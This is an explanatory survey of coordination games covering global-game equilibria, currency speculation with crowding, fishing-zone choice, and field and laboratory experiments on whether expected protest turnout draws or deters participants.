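All this describes what an equilibrium must look like if one exists. The 2007 journal version also claims to prove that one always exists. The proof uses Glicksberg's fixed-point theorem, which requires the set of possible strategies to be compact. Roughly, this means that for any margin of error, there is a finite list of strategies such that every possible strategy is within that margin of one on the list.

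Hoffmann and Sabarwal (2014), in a comment on the article, showed that the set is not compact under the distance used in the proof, which is the largest difference between two strategies at any signal. The theorem therefore doesn't apply. Given any finite list of strategies, one can construct a new strategy that is far from all of them by making it differ from the first at one signal, from the second at another, and so on. There are always enough signals to do this.

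Karp and colleagues established the condition for a threshold equilibrium by calculating the payoffs directly, so the gap does not affect it. The gap also does not affect the limits on bands or the argument against steadily rising probabilities, since neither assumes that an equilibrium exists. But the proof no longer guarantees an equilibrium when crowding is too strong for a threshold. Hoffmann and Sabarwal did not show that there is none, and their comment does not discuss the different theorem used in the 2003 working paper. They later proved, in *Equilibrium Existence in Global Games With General Payoff Structures* (2017), that an equilibrium exists if the number of players is finite.

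### Speculators who spoil one another's profits

*Competing to Coordinate* (Bunsupha and Ahuja, 2018) finds an exact equilibrium for a related game in which a large population of speculators can attack a currency. A central bank has promised to exchange its currency at a price of 1. Each speculator can borrow the currency and sell it at that price, hoping to buy it back for less. The bank abandons its promise if the share of speculators who sell, A, is at least c, which depends on the bank's reserves. An attack is more attractive when c is low, so θ here is −c.

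Speculators need one another to force the bank to abandon its fixed exchange rate, but afterwards they all have to buy the currency back, which raises its price. Suppose the fixed price is 1, selling costs 0.1, and the price after a successful attack is 0.5 + 0.5A, where A is the share of speculators who attack. Each attacker then gains 0.4 − 0.5A if the attack succeeds and loses 0.1 if it fails. The gain from a successful attack falls to zero when 80% of speculators attack.

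If everyone knows that c is between 0 and 0.8, there are two stable outcomes, one in which nobody attacks and one in which 80% do. Even if c is below zero and the bank is sure to give up, only 80% attack, because attackers would lose money if more joined.

With private signals of c and ε = 0.05, the equilibrium is a series of bands. Nobody attacks on a signal above 0.39. People attack on signals between 0.31 and 0.39, stay out between 0.29 and 0.31, attack again between 0.21 and 0.29, and so on without end. For any given c, signals are spread over a range of 0.1, which is the combined width of one attacking band and one gap. So whenever c is below 0.36, exactly 80% of speculators have signals in an attacking band. The attack then makes no profit, so those with signals in the gaps lose nothing by staying out.

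Although individual behaviour is erratic, the share of speculators who attack never falls as the bank gets weaker. This is the only equilibrium in which that share moves in only one direction. As signals become more precise, the bands narrow and the outcome approaches one where each speculator attacks with a probability of 80% when c is below 0.4 and never attacks when c is above 0.4.

The limit of 0.4 comes from a version of the integral formula. A speculator with a signal at the edge of the first band considers every A between 0 and 0.8 equally likely while the attack is building up. If A is below 0.4, the attack fails and she loses 0.1. If A is between 0.4 and 0.8, she gains 0.1 on average, so she is indifferent between attacking and not attacking.

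If selling did not affect the later price, a successful attack would always gain 0.4, and the bank would give up whenever c was below 0.8. Crowding therefore protects the bank, and it can reverse which of two currencies is more vulnerable. If a second currency would always fall to 0.6 because many people trade it, a successful attack on it would gain only 0.3, but its central bank would give up whenever c was below 0.75. Limiting how many speculators may sell can make an attack more likely to succeed by reducing the crowding that discourages them.

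If attacking is still profitable when everyone attacks, the bands disappear. Bunsupha and Ahuja prove that a threshold is then the only equilibrium, even though each additional attacker lowers the others' gains. The payoff gap changes sign only once, from negative to positive, when the attack becomes large enough to succeed.

### Where fishing boats go

Hicks, Horrace and Schnier (2011), in *Strategic Substitutes or Complements?*, used records of the fleet that catches yellowfin sole off Alaska to look for a payoff that rises and then falls with crowding. The records cover 43 large vessels that chose among 71 zones each day from 2000 to 2004. Boats near one another can help in an emergency, but their gear can get tangled and they deplete the same fish.

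Boats may also gather in a zone because it is good in ways researchers cannot observe. Hicks and colleagues used conditions in the other zones to separate this unobserved quality from the boats' effect on one another. If the other zones get worse, more boats come to this one for reasons unrelated to its own quality.

They found that a zone became more attractive as its share of the day's fishing rose to about 36%, and less attractive from there to about 61%. A more flexible method put the two turning points at about 20% and 52%. Above the second, the zone seemed to become more attractive again, but fewer than 0.5% of the observations were in that range.

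Without the correction for unobserved quality, the main estimates showed no such reversal. The evidence for crowding also depends on a minority of the observations, since between 76% and 95% of them were below the first turning point. Having so many observations there does not fit easily with the theory that Hicks and colleagues developed alongside the estimates. If two zones are both on the rising part of f, a few boats moving between them make the new zone better and the old one worse, so others should follow until one zone empties or becomes crowded. Differences in how far each boat has to travel might prevent this.

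The model also assumes that captains know how many fish are in each zone. If they don't, they may follow other boats because those boats seem to have found fish. A zone with more boats would then attract others even if the boats did nothing to help one another.

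## Whether a large expected turnout draws people to a protest or keeps them away

Some people avoid a protest when they expect few others to come, because joining seems futile or dangerous. Others stay away when they expect a large turnout, because the protest can succeed without them.

### How turnout enters the payoffs

Suppose a successful protest is worth S to everyone who shares its aims and a further W to those who took part, and that the chance of success equals A. Then

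- payoff of protesting = θ + (S + W)A
- payoff of staying at home = SA

The payoff gap between protesting and staying home is θ + WA, where θ is what a person would get from protesting alone, which is usually negative. S drops out because people who stay home enjoy a better law or a new government as much as those who march. So even if more protesters make success more likely, decisions to protest are complements only if participants get something from success, or from the crowd, that people who stay home do not.

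Most of the models that Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) review in *Protests as Strategic Games* assume that protests are complements, meaning that a person gains more from joining when more others join. In some, people who joined a successful uprising gain status under the new regime or take pride in having been there. In others, a larger crowd lowers each person's risk of arrest, or anger is more satisfying to express in company.

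The case for substitutes depends on S. The formula ignores one person's own effect on the chance of success, which can matter in a small group. Suppose 100 people are considering a protest, the authorities will give way if at least 20 turn up, and W is zero. One person's attendance changes the outcome only if exactly 19 of the other 99 attend.

| Chance that each of the others attends | Chance that one more person makes the difference |
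|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% |
| 15% | 5.4% |
| 20% | 9.9% |
| 25% | 3.9% |
| 30% | 0.5% |

If success is worth 20 times the trouble of attending, a potential protester goes only if her chance of changing the outcome is above 5%. So she stays at home when she expects 10% of the others to attend, goes when she expects 15% or 20%, and stays at home again at 25%. As with Schelling's committee meeting, people's decisions to attend are complements at low turnout and substitutes at high turnout.

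In a population of 100,000 with a target of 20,000 protesters, one person's chance of deciding whether the protest reaches its target is at most about 0.3%, even if people expect turnout to be right on target. Free-riding can therefore explain behaviour at large marches only if people overestimate their influence or feel a duty to help that weakens when many others are helping.

### A destructive protest

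Protesters can harm one another and still make one another more willing to protest. In *Spreading Information via Social Networks*, Awaya and Krishna (2024) describe a regime that falls only if it is weak and every member of a group protests. Each protester bears a cost c and does damage d to everybody, for example by burning buses. If the regime falls, each person gets a reward R larger than c + d.

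Suppose there are five people, with c = 1, d = 1 and R = 3, and they know that the regime is weak.

| Others who protest | Payoff of protesting | Payoff of staying at home | Payoff gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | −5 | −3 | −2 |
| 4 | −3 | −4 | 1 |

If all four others protest instead of none, a person who stays at home loses 4 and a person who protests loses 1. Protesting therefore goes from 2 worse than staying at home to 1 better, so the actions are complements, as in the weapons game. The externality is not negative at every step, because the last of the others to join brings down the regime, which leaves a protester 2 better off. "All protest" and "none protest" are both equilibria. The regime falls in the first, but everybody gets −3, compared with 0 in the second.

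A person who is unsure protests only if she thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the regime is weak and everybody else will come. Awaya and Krishna ask how news of the regime's weakness should spread to make people this confident. Suppose an informed outsider tells one of five people, who tells a friend, and so on, and each message has a 5% chance of getting lost. The first person to hear thinks there is an 81% chance (0.95⁴) that the news will reach the other four, which is enough. People further along the chain are even more confident, because they know that everybody before them has heard. If the outsider instead tells each person separately, everyone who hears is 81% sure that the others have heard too.

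In either case, all five protest 77% of the time in the best equilibrium for bringing down a weak regime. If 10% of messages get lost, the first person's confidence falls to 66% and nobody protests. Awaya and Krishna prove that the shape of the network doesn't matter as long as it has no loops and the outsider starts with one person in each separate part of it. Telling everybody directly informs more people about the regime than a chain does, but people in a chain learn more about who else knows.

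### The Hong Kong experiment

Pro-democracy groups in Hong Kong marched every year on 1 July, the anniversary of the territory's return to China in 1997. Turnout seemed to matter, since the government withdrew a security bill after about half a million people marched in 2003. Before the 2016 march, Cantoni and colleagues ran an experiment with students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Their main sample is the 1,234 students who grew up in Hong Kong and completed all three surveys.

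A week before the march, students said whether they planned to go. They also guessed what percentage of the study participants planned to go and what percentage actually would. They earned 10 Hong Kong dollars, a little over one US dollar, for each guess within two percentage points of the truth. Seventeen percent planned to go. The average guess of that percentage was close to correct, but individual guesses varied widely.

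The day before the march, Cantoni and colleagues told a random two thirds of the students the true figure and reminded them of their own guess. All students then guessed again how many would actually go. Two weeks after the march, they reported whether they had gone.

| First guess | Effect of the news on expected turnout | Marched without the news | Marched with the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | +4.5 points | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
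| Above 17% | −9.5 points | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students became less likely to march when they learned that more of the other students planned to go than they had thought, and more likely when they learned that fewer did. From these responses, Cantoni and colleagues estimate that expecting one percentage point more turnout among other students lowered a student's own chance of marching by about 0.55 percentage points. They warn against taking this number too literally, because the information also changed the turnout students expected across the city.

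Only 37 students in the sample marched, so the estimates depend on few marchers. The effect on students who had guessed too low is significant only at the 10% level. The effect on those who had guessed too high is much clearer, and it held up when Cantoni and colleagues compared it with the results of 10,000 simulated random assignments.

The researchers conclude that marching was a strategic substitute, partly because the most obvious errors would have made it look like a complement. Students might have taken a high turnout estimate as a sign that the cause was good, or that the researchers wanted them to march, and either would have made them more likely to report marching. Some may have lied about marching, but the students were quite open about their politics. Almost half said directly that they supported independence for Hong Kong, and a technique that hid individual answers did not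 produce a significantly higher figure. The technique did reveal hidden support for political violence, which suggests that it worked.

### Three reasons for staying away from a big march

Cantoni and colleagues offer three explanations, each with some support in their surveys. One is that the march may have needed a certain turnout to win a concession or show that the movement was still active, so students who expected a large crowd felt less need to go. More altruistic students were more likely to march, as we would expect if marching was a contribution to a common good.

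Students also thought the authorities were more likely to crack down on a larger protest, although they thought it was more likely to succeed too. Finally, joining a small protest may be better proof of commitment than joining a large one. Among students who marched, those who had learned that turnout would be lower than they expected had friends with stronger anti-government views than the other marchers' friends.

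All three explanations make marching a substitute, but they imply different externalities. If students stay away because the march can succeed without them, each marcher helps everyone who shares the cause, and too few people march. If they stay away because crowds provoke the police or make marching less impressive, each marcher harms the others in that respect. The experiment measured only the change in willingness, so it cannot show which externality was larger.

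### What the students' guesses measured

Canen and Chakraborty (2022), in *Choosing the Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation*, question how to interpret students' guesses about turnout. A student who is paid for guessing within two percentage points of the truth does best to report roughly the turnout she thinks most likely. But her decision to march should depend on the average turnout she expects, which can be different. Suppose she thinks 14% is most likely but gives some weight to much larger numbers, so her average is 27%. Learning that the true figure is 17% raises her most likely value and lowers her average. If she then stays home, she seems to avoid crowds, although she may have stayed home because she now expects a smaller one.

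Cantoni and colleagues noted that their payments rewarded students for guessing the value they thought most likely, which equals the average of a student's beliefs if those beliefs are symmetric with a single peak. Canen and Chakraborty later fitted distributions of beliefs to the students' answers and found that, for more than a third of students, the average would have moved in the opposite direction to the reported guess.

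The objection is much weaker for students who had guessed above 17%. Canen and Chakraborty use beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1. When such a curve has a single peak, its average lies between the peak and one half. So a student whose most likely value is above 17% also has an average above 17%, and the news should lower both. These students marched more often after hearing it, which still points to substitutes. For students who had guessed too low, the results could fit either account.

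### Climate strikes and rival protests in Germany

Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021), in *Free-Riding for Future*, used almost the same design before the global climate strike of 20 September 2019. They surveyed 1,510 adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne, of whom 11% took part in their local rally. In the first survey, 33% to 37% of respondents in each city had said they planned or were inclined to go. Hearing this raised expected turnout by about 4 points among people who had guessed too low and lowered it by about 6 points among the rest.

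Jarke-Neuert and colleagues estimate that expecting turnout to be one percentage point higher reduced a person's chance of attending by about two thirds of a point, close to the Hong Kong figure. In the raw data, people who expected a higher turnout were more likely to attend, perhaps because enthusiasts assume that others are enthusiastic too. The negative effect appeared only when they isolated the changes in belief caused by information they had assigned at random. The estimate assumes that this information affected attendance only through expected turnout. The researchers did not pay for accurate guesses, so it is unclear whether people reported an average or a most likely value.

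In *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2022) found that a large expected turnout can either draw people to a protest or keep them away. They studied two protests organised by the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019, and the left-wing counter-protests against them. The researchers used Facebook advertisements to recruit 1,464 potential protesters, about a third of whom were certain they would take part. Each person saw either a high or a low expert forecast of turnout for each side. In Berlin, for example, the forecasts were 10,000 and 5,000.

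| Supporters of | Effect of a high forecast for their own side on the share intending to protest |
|---|---|
| The AfD protest | −6.1 points |
| The counter-protest | +5.8 points |

Forecasts for the opposing side had no detectable effect on either group. The direction of the effects does not depend on how people reported their beliefs, because the study compares people who saw different forecasts. But the main results concern intentions. Hager and colleagues also asked people to send a photograph of themselves at the protest, and few did, all of them in Berlin. Left-wing supporters who had seen the high forecast sent more photographs, a difference significant at the 10% level. Right-wing supporters who had seen it sent fewer, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

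Hager and colleagues attribute the contrast to the social side of protesting. Left-wing supporters knew more people who had protested before and were more likely to call protests fun. Berlin's nightclubs joined the counter-protest with electronic music, while the AfD offered only speeches. In a survey of the general population, 43% said they would praise the counter-protesters and 24% said they would scorn them. For the AfD protesters, the figures were 20% and 54%. A larger crowd might therefore bring a left-wing protester more company and approval, and a right-wing protester more scorn. Hager and colleagues did not specify these explanations in advance and call their evidence for them tentative.

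### Goals, size and risk

Jarke-Neuert and colleagues cite a model by Shadmehr in which protests with modest goals are substitutes and attempts to overthrow the whole political order are complements. Cantoni and colleagues similarly expect substitutes in long-running movements, where turnout is an achievement in itself, and complements in single uprisings that either topple a regime or fail. The Hong Kong march and the climate strike fit these predictions, but the Berlin and Erfurt counter-protests were complements even though they defended the existing order.

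Size doesn't explain the difference within Germany either. Both sides in Berlin saw the same pair of forecasts, but a high forecast drew supporters to the counter-protest and put them off the AfD protest. About 25,000 people eventually joined the counter-protest and 5,000 joined the AfD protest. If people stayed home simply because enough others were going, the high forecast should have had the opposite effects, unless right-wing supporters thought their side needed far fewer people. Size may still matter within a movement. Cantoni and colleagues accept that even at the same Hong Kong march, the effect of expected turnout might have had a different sign at another level of turnout.

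The risk of punishment could make a large expected turnout either attract or deter people. A government that tolerates small protests may use force against large ones, so each additional protester raises the risk to the others. Where any protest is illegal and punishment is nearly certain, a larger crowd mainly spreads the risk over more people. Cantoni and colleagues expect higher turnout to draw people in under those conditions, but none of these experiments took place in such a setting.

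Other evidence for complements comes from settings where people probably learned about those close to them. Jarke-Neuert and colleagues describe a study by González, who found that Chilean students were more likely to skip school on days of national protest in 2011 if others in their networks did. Manacorda and Tesei found that mobile phones increased protest in Africa during economic downturns, and the pattern was consistent with people joining when their neighbours do. Cantoni and colleagues, commenting on earlier versions of both studies, object that people may also have learned from their contacts where to meet or how bad things were. That would make them protest together even if turnout did not matter to them.

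Friends and strangers might also have opposite effects. A friend's company makes a march more appealing, while a large crowd of strangers mostly makes one's own presence less necessary. Cantoni and colleagues think the students they studied already knew whether their close friends would march, so the news probably changed only what they expected other people to do. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to change expectations about friends and strangers independently.

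## Laboratory experiments on thresholds, crowding and cooperation

The protest experiments changed what people expected of others, but the researchers could not know how much each person valued a larger crowd. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows e₁ and e₀. She can then calculate the threshold the theory predicts and compare it with how people act when playing for money.

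### Attacks with private and public information

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels tested the theory of global games on 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. They first reported the experiment in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001) and later published it as *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004). The 2001 version describes 25 sessions with 15 players each. A safe action paid 20 points in one half of a session and 50 in the other. A risky action paid θ if enough players chose it and nothing otherwise. θ was equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 90, and the risky action needed fewer players to succeed when θ was higher. At θ = 50, it needed 5 of the 15 players in some sessions and 8 in the others.

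The game imitates an attack on a currency, although the instructions did not mention one. More players taking the risky action can only help those who take it and does not affect the others' payoffs, so e₁ is positive, e₀ is zero and the actions are complements. If the safe action pays 20 and everyone knows θ, "all act" and "none act" are both equilibria from θ = 20 up to a value above 70, at which one player can succeed alone.

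In each of 16 rounds, the students made ten decisions, each for a different value of θ, in random order. In 12 sessions, each student saw a private signal within 10 points of θ. In the other 13, everyone saw θ itself. After each round, they learned how many had taken the risky action and whether it had succeeded.

Most students used thresholds without being told to. In the first round, 72% of first-time participants made ten choices that fitted a sensible threshold, and the average over all rounds was 92%. The table compares the thresholds the theory predicts with the average thresholds students used in the last four rounds of each half. When everyone knows θ, the predicted threshold is the limit of the global-game threshold as private signals become exact.

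| Safe payoff | Players needed at θ = 50 | Private signals: predicted | Private signals: observed | θ known: predicted | θ known: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 32.4 | 29.8 | 33.3 | 26.3 |
| 20 | 8 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 44.0 | 37.8 |
| 50 | 5 | 61.0 | 55.2 | 60.0 | 53.0 |
| 50 | 8 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 64.0 | 52.6 |

With private signals, the theory correctly predicts the direction of every change in the students' thresholds, which rose when the safe action paid more and when success needed more people. The predicted thresholds are close to the observed ones when the safe payoff is 20, but 6 to 9 points too high when it is 50. With θ known, the observed thresholds are all below the predicted ones but above the safe payoff, which is the threshold that would have earned the students most if all had used it.

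Replacing private signals with exact knowledge of θ lowered the threshold by between 2 and 4.5 points in all four cases. Students therefore coordinated better and earned more when they all saw θ. A central bank defending its currency would prefer private signals, because attacks succeed more often when everyone sees θ. According to the theory, exact knowledge should have raised the threshold by one or two points when the safe payoff was 20 and lowered it by about as much when it was 50.

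Heinemann and colleagues found no sign that public information makes attacks unpredictable. Some economists had feared it would, since it brings back the multiple equilibria. In 24 of the 26 half-sessions with θ known, a single value of θ separated every failed attempt from every successful one, and thresholds varied no more between groups than with private signals.

The students were less cautious than the table's predictions for known θ, which use Morris and Shin's shortcut of treating every A as equally likely. Assuming that each student expected every other student to act with a probability of two thirds fits better. It gives thresholds of 23.5, 40, 50 and 52, but Heinemann and colleagues chose the two thirds after seeing the data. Many students wrote that they took the risky action when θ exceeded the safe payoff by some margin, such as 10 or 20, which they adjusted with experience.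 The margin seems to have carried over from the first half of a session to the second. Students who began with a safe payoff of 50, where coordination was easier, later used thresholds about 5 points lower for a safe payoff of 20 than students who began with 20.

The students were bold, but no group settled on a threshold that needed more than 12 of the 15 players. Heinemann and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil in which a good outcome required everyone to participate. Pairs of players achieved it, but groups of 14 to 16 did not.

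Lenders deciding whether to leave their money in a troubled firm face nearly the same game, with staying as the risky action. If they behaved like these students, they would stay with less sound firms when they all had the same exact information. Heinemann and colleagues conclude that regulators should require firms to give lenders precise common information. But the game omits much of what matters in a bank run, including the queue and the depositors who need their money at once.

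### What happens as signals become more precise

Szkup and Trevino (2020), in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, varied the precision of private signals about θ in a two-player game. The computer drew θ from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50. The safe action paid 0. The risky action cost 18 and returned θ if both players took it or if θ was at least 100, so a player who took it alone when θ was below 100 lost 18. Each player kept the same partner for 50 rounds, and after each round both learned θ and how many of them had taken the risky action.

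When the players know θ, both acting is the better equilibrium whenever θ is above 18. A player who thinks her partner is equally likely to act or not needs θ to be above 36 to act, and global games select this threshold as the noise vanishes. More noise lowers the predicted threshold. Suppose the signals have a standard deviation of 20 and a player sees 18.7. Since θ is 50 on average, she estimates it at 23 and thinks there is a 56% chance that her partner's signal is higher than hers. Her partner is also more likely to act when θ is high, which is when acting together pays most. Together these effects make her expected gain from acting equal to the cost of 18, so 18.7 is the predicted threshold.

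Szkup and Trevino ran the game with 144 students and then with 58 others. In each round, the second group also reported their estimates of θ and of the chance that their partner would act. The table gives average thresholds for the second half of each session.

| Standard deviation of the signals | Predicted threshold | Observed | Observed when players reported beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (θ known) | anywhere from 18 to 100 | 22.1 | – |
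| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 |

About 93% of the students in the first group used thresholds. In theory, more precise signals should have made them more cautious, but the students became bolder. When students knew θ, more than three quarters used a threshold of 18, the best one for the pair. Students with the most precise signals earned 34.5 tokens a round, more than the 23.6 they would have earned by following the theory. Those with the noisiest signals earned 29.7, less than the 31.4 they would have earned by following it.

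The reported beliefs help to explain the reversal. Students estimated θ quite well, but compared with the theory, they were too optimistic about their partners when signals were precise and too pessimistic when signals were noisy. Their partners' actual behaviour roughly matched these beliefs. Szkup and Trevino suggest that people who feel sure about the state also feel sure that others will cooperate. They had built this idea into a model to fit the first results, so those results can't test it independently, but the reported beliefs can.

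In theory, optimistic players also have little reason to become more cautious. If signals have a standard deviation of 1 and a player's partner acts on signals above 19.2, her best reply is to act above about 20.8. If the two kept best-replying to each other, they would need about nine steps to get halfway to the predicted 35.3, and each step would change their choices on only a few signals. With the noisiest signals, the best reply to a partner who acts above 40.7 is to act above about 31. Students were more cautious than that, so a dislike of risk may have added to their pessimism, although Szkup and Trevino find that it can't explain the whole pattern.

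Szkup and Trevino found similar thresholds when students with precise signals kept the same partner and when they met a new one in every round, so having a fixed partner may not have encouraged cooperation. The number of players may matter more. Heinemann and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter, also with pairs, in which players moved to the global-game prediction both with private and with common information. But the predicted action in that game also had the best worst-case payoff, so caution alone would have led players to choose it.

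### Entering a crowded market

The laboratory counterpart of the lake is the market-entry game, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced in the 1980s. Each player either stays out for a fixed payment or enters a market that pays less as more players enter. In the version in Duffy and Hopkins's *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games* (2004), six players choose at the same time. Staying out pays $8, and entering pays $8 + 2 × (2.1 − m), where m is the number who enter.

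| Number who enter | Payoff of each entrant | Group's total gain over nobody entering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.20 | $2.20 |
| 2 | $8.20 | $0.40 |
| 3 | $6.20 | −$5.40 |
| 4 | $4.20 | −$15.20 |

Here e₁ is negative and e₀ is zero, so entry decisions are substitutes. In equilibrium, exactly two of the six players can enter, and they could be any two. There is also an equilibrium in which each player enters with a probability of 22%, so 1.3 enter on average. As on the lake, too many enter, since the group would earn the most with one entrant.

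Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995), in *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players*, had 20 players repeatedly choose whether to enter a market after learning its capacity, the number of entrants beyond which entering pays less than staying out. Total entry quickly approached the equilibrium, although players used very different rules for deciding when to enter. Rapoport, Seale and colleagues (1998), in *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games*, varied the capacity at random and found that practice did not reduce the differences between players. Duffy and Hopkins similarly report that total entry in the earlier experiments looked like an equilibrium, but individuals seldom behaved as any equilibrium requires, with some always making the same choice and others switching back and forth.

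Duffy and Hopkins tested whether players would eventually sort themselves into permanent entrants and permanent outsiders, as two standard models of learning predict. Nine groups each played the same game for 100 rounds. Three groups learned only their own payoffs, three also knew the payoff formula and the number who had entered, and three had all of this information and also saw what each of the others had chosen.

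Average entry was between 1.65 and 2.4 players in all nine groups, close to the equilibrium range but sometimes slightly above it. Sorting into players who always entered and players who always stayed out depended on whether players could identify one another. Of the three groups where they could, one had the same two players enter in each of the last 46 rounds, another had the same two enter in each of the last 15, and the third was sorted for only seven rounds. None of the other six groups was fully sorted over the last ten rounds. The learning models predict no benefit from seeing individual choices, but a player who knows that the same two people always enter has a clear reason to stay out.

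Unsorted entry was so costly that, over the 100 rounds, every group averaged less than the $8 a round each player could have had by staying out. A group can lose money even when the average number of entrants is right. If the number alternates between one and three, the average is two, but the group loses $1.60 a round, whereas it would gain $0.40 with two entrants every time.

These results support the theory for crowding when everyone knows the state, since it predicts how many people act, but not which ones. They do not test the threshold for private signals, or the condition that the noise must be large enough, 2ε ≥ |r|, because players knew the capacity or could only learn about it from their payoffs. Lasting differences between players might have some of the same effect as that noise, if the bolder ones enter at capacities where others stay out.

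### Separating help from willingness

In all these games e₀ is zero, so the sign of the externality and the kind of game go together. Potters and Suetens varied them independently by giving each of 55 pairs of students one of four games to play for 30 paid rounds. In each round, both players chose a number between 0 and 28. If both played selfishly, they would choose 14 and earn 27.7 points each. Their best joint choice was 25.5 when higher numbers helped the other player and 2.5 when higher numbers harmed them, and it paid 41.9 each. A player who exploited a fully cooperative partner earned 60.1. These payoffs were the same in all four games.

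Potters and Suetens measured cooperation on a scale on which 0 is the selfish equilibrium and 1 the best joint choice.

| | Negative externality | Positive externality |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Substitutes | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The sign of the externality made no significant difference to cooperation, although several earlier experiments had found more cooperation with positive externalities and one had found less. Cooperation was much higher when actions were complements, averaging 0.45, than when they were substitutes, averaging 0.20.

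To see why, suppose that in the games with a positive externality, one player raises her number from 14 to 16 to encourage cooperation. With complements, a selfish partner's best reply is to rise to 14.6. Her payoff goes from 27.7 to about 28.3, so she gains by leading even if her partner cares only about himself. With substitutes, his best reply is to drop to 13.4. Her payoff then falls to about 26, while his rises.

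The same mechanism makes any unusual behaviour matter more under complements. If one player chooses 25.5 and the other replies selfishly, their average choice is 21.5 with complements and 18 with substitutes, against 14 in equilibrium. Potters and Suetens took this idea from Haltiwanger and Waldman, who argued that the same mixture of cooperative and selfish people moves the total further from equilibrium under complements. The mechanism could also explain why total entry stayed near the equilibrium while thresholds for attacking did not. Each extra entrant to a crowded market drives someone else out, whereas a player known to attack readily makes others readier to attack.

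Even so, 11 pairs reached full cooperation under each condition, after an average of 7 rounds with complements and 14 with substitutes, and mostly kept it up until the last few rounds. Among the remaining pairs, cooperation averaged 0.20 with complements and −0.08 with substitutes, the latter slightly below the selfish equilibrium. Players also followed their partners' moves under substitutes, though less strongly than under complements and against their own self-interest. This suggests that many people return a favour even when doing so lowers their own payoff. Potters and Suetens later found that stronger rewards for choosing the best reply can increase cooperation, provided that best replies also respond more steeply to the partner's choice.

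Under complements, a player can safely lead toward cooperation only in small steps. One who jumps straight to 25.5 and meets a selfish reply earns about 5.9 points with complements and 10.6 with substitutes. Mermer, Müller and Suetens (2021), in *Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes*, found that this difference in risk affects how people begin. In repeated games without a fixed last round, first choices were significantly more cooperative under substitutes. The gap did not last, because players under complements were more inclined to follow a partner's cooperative moves.
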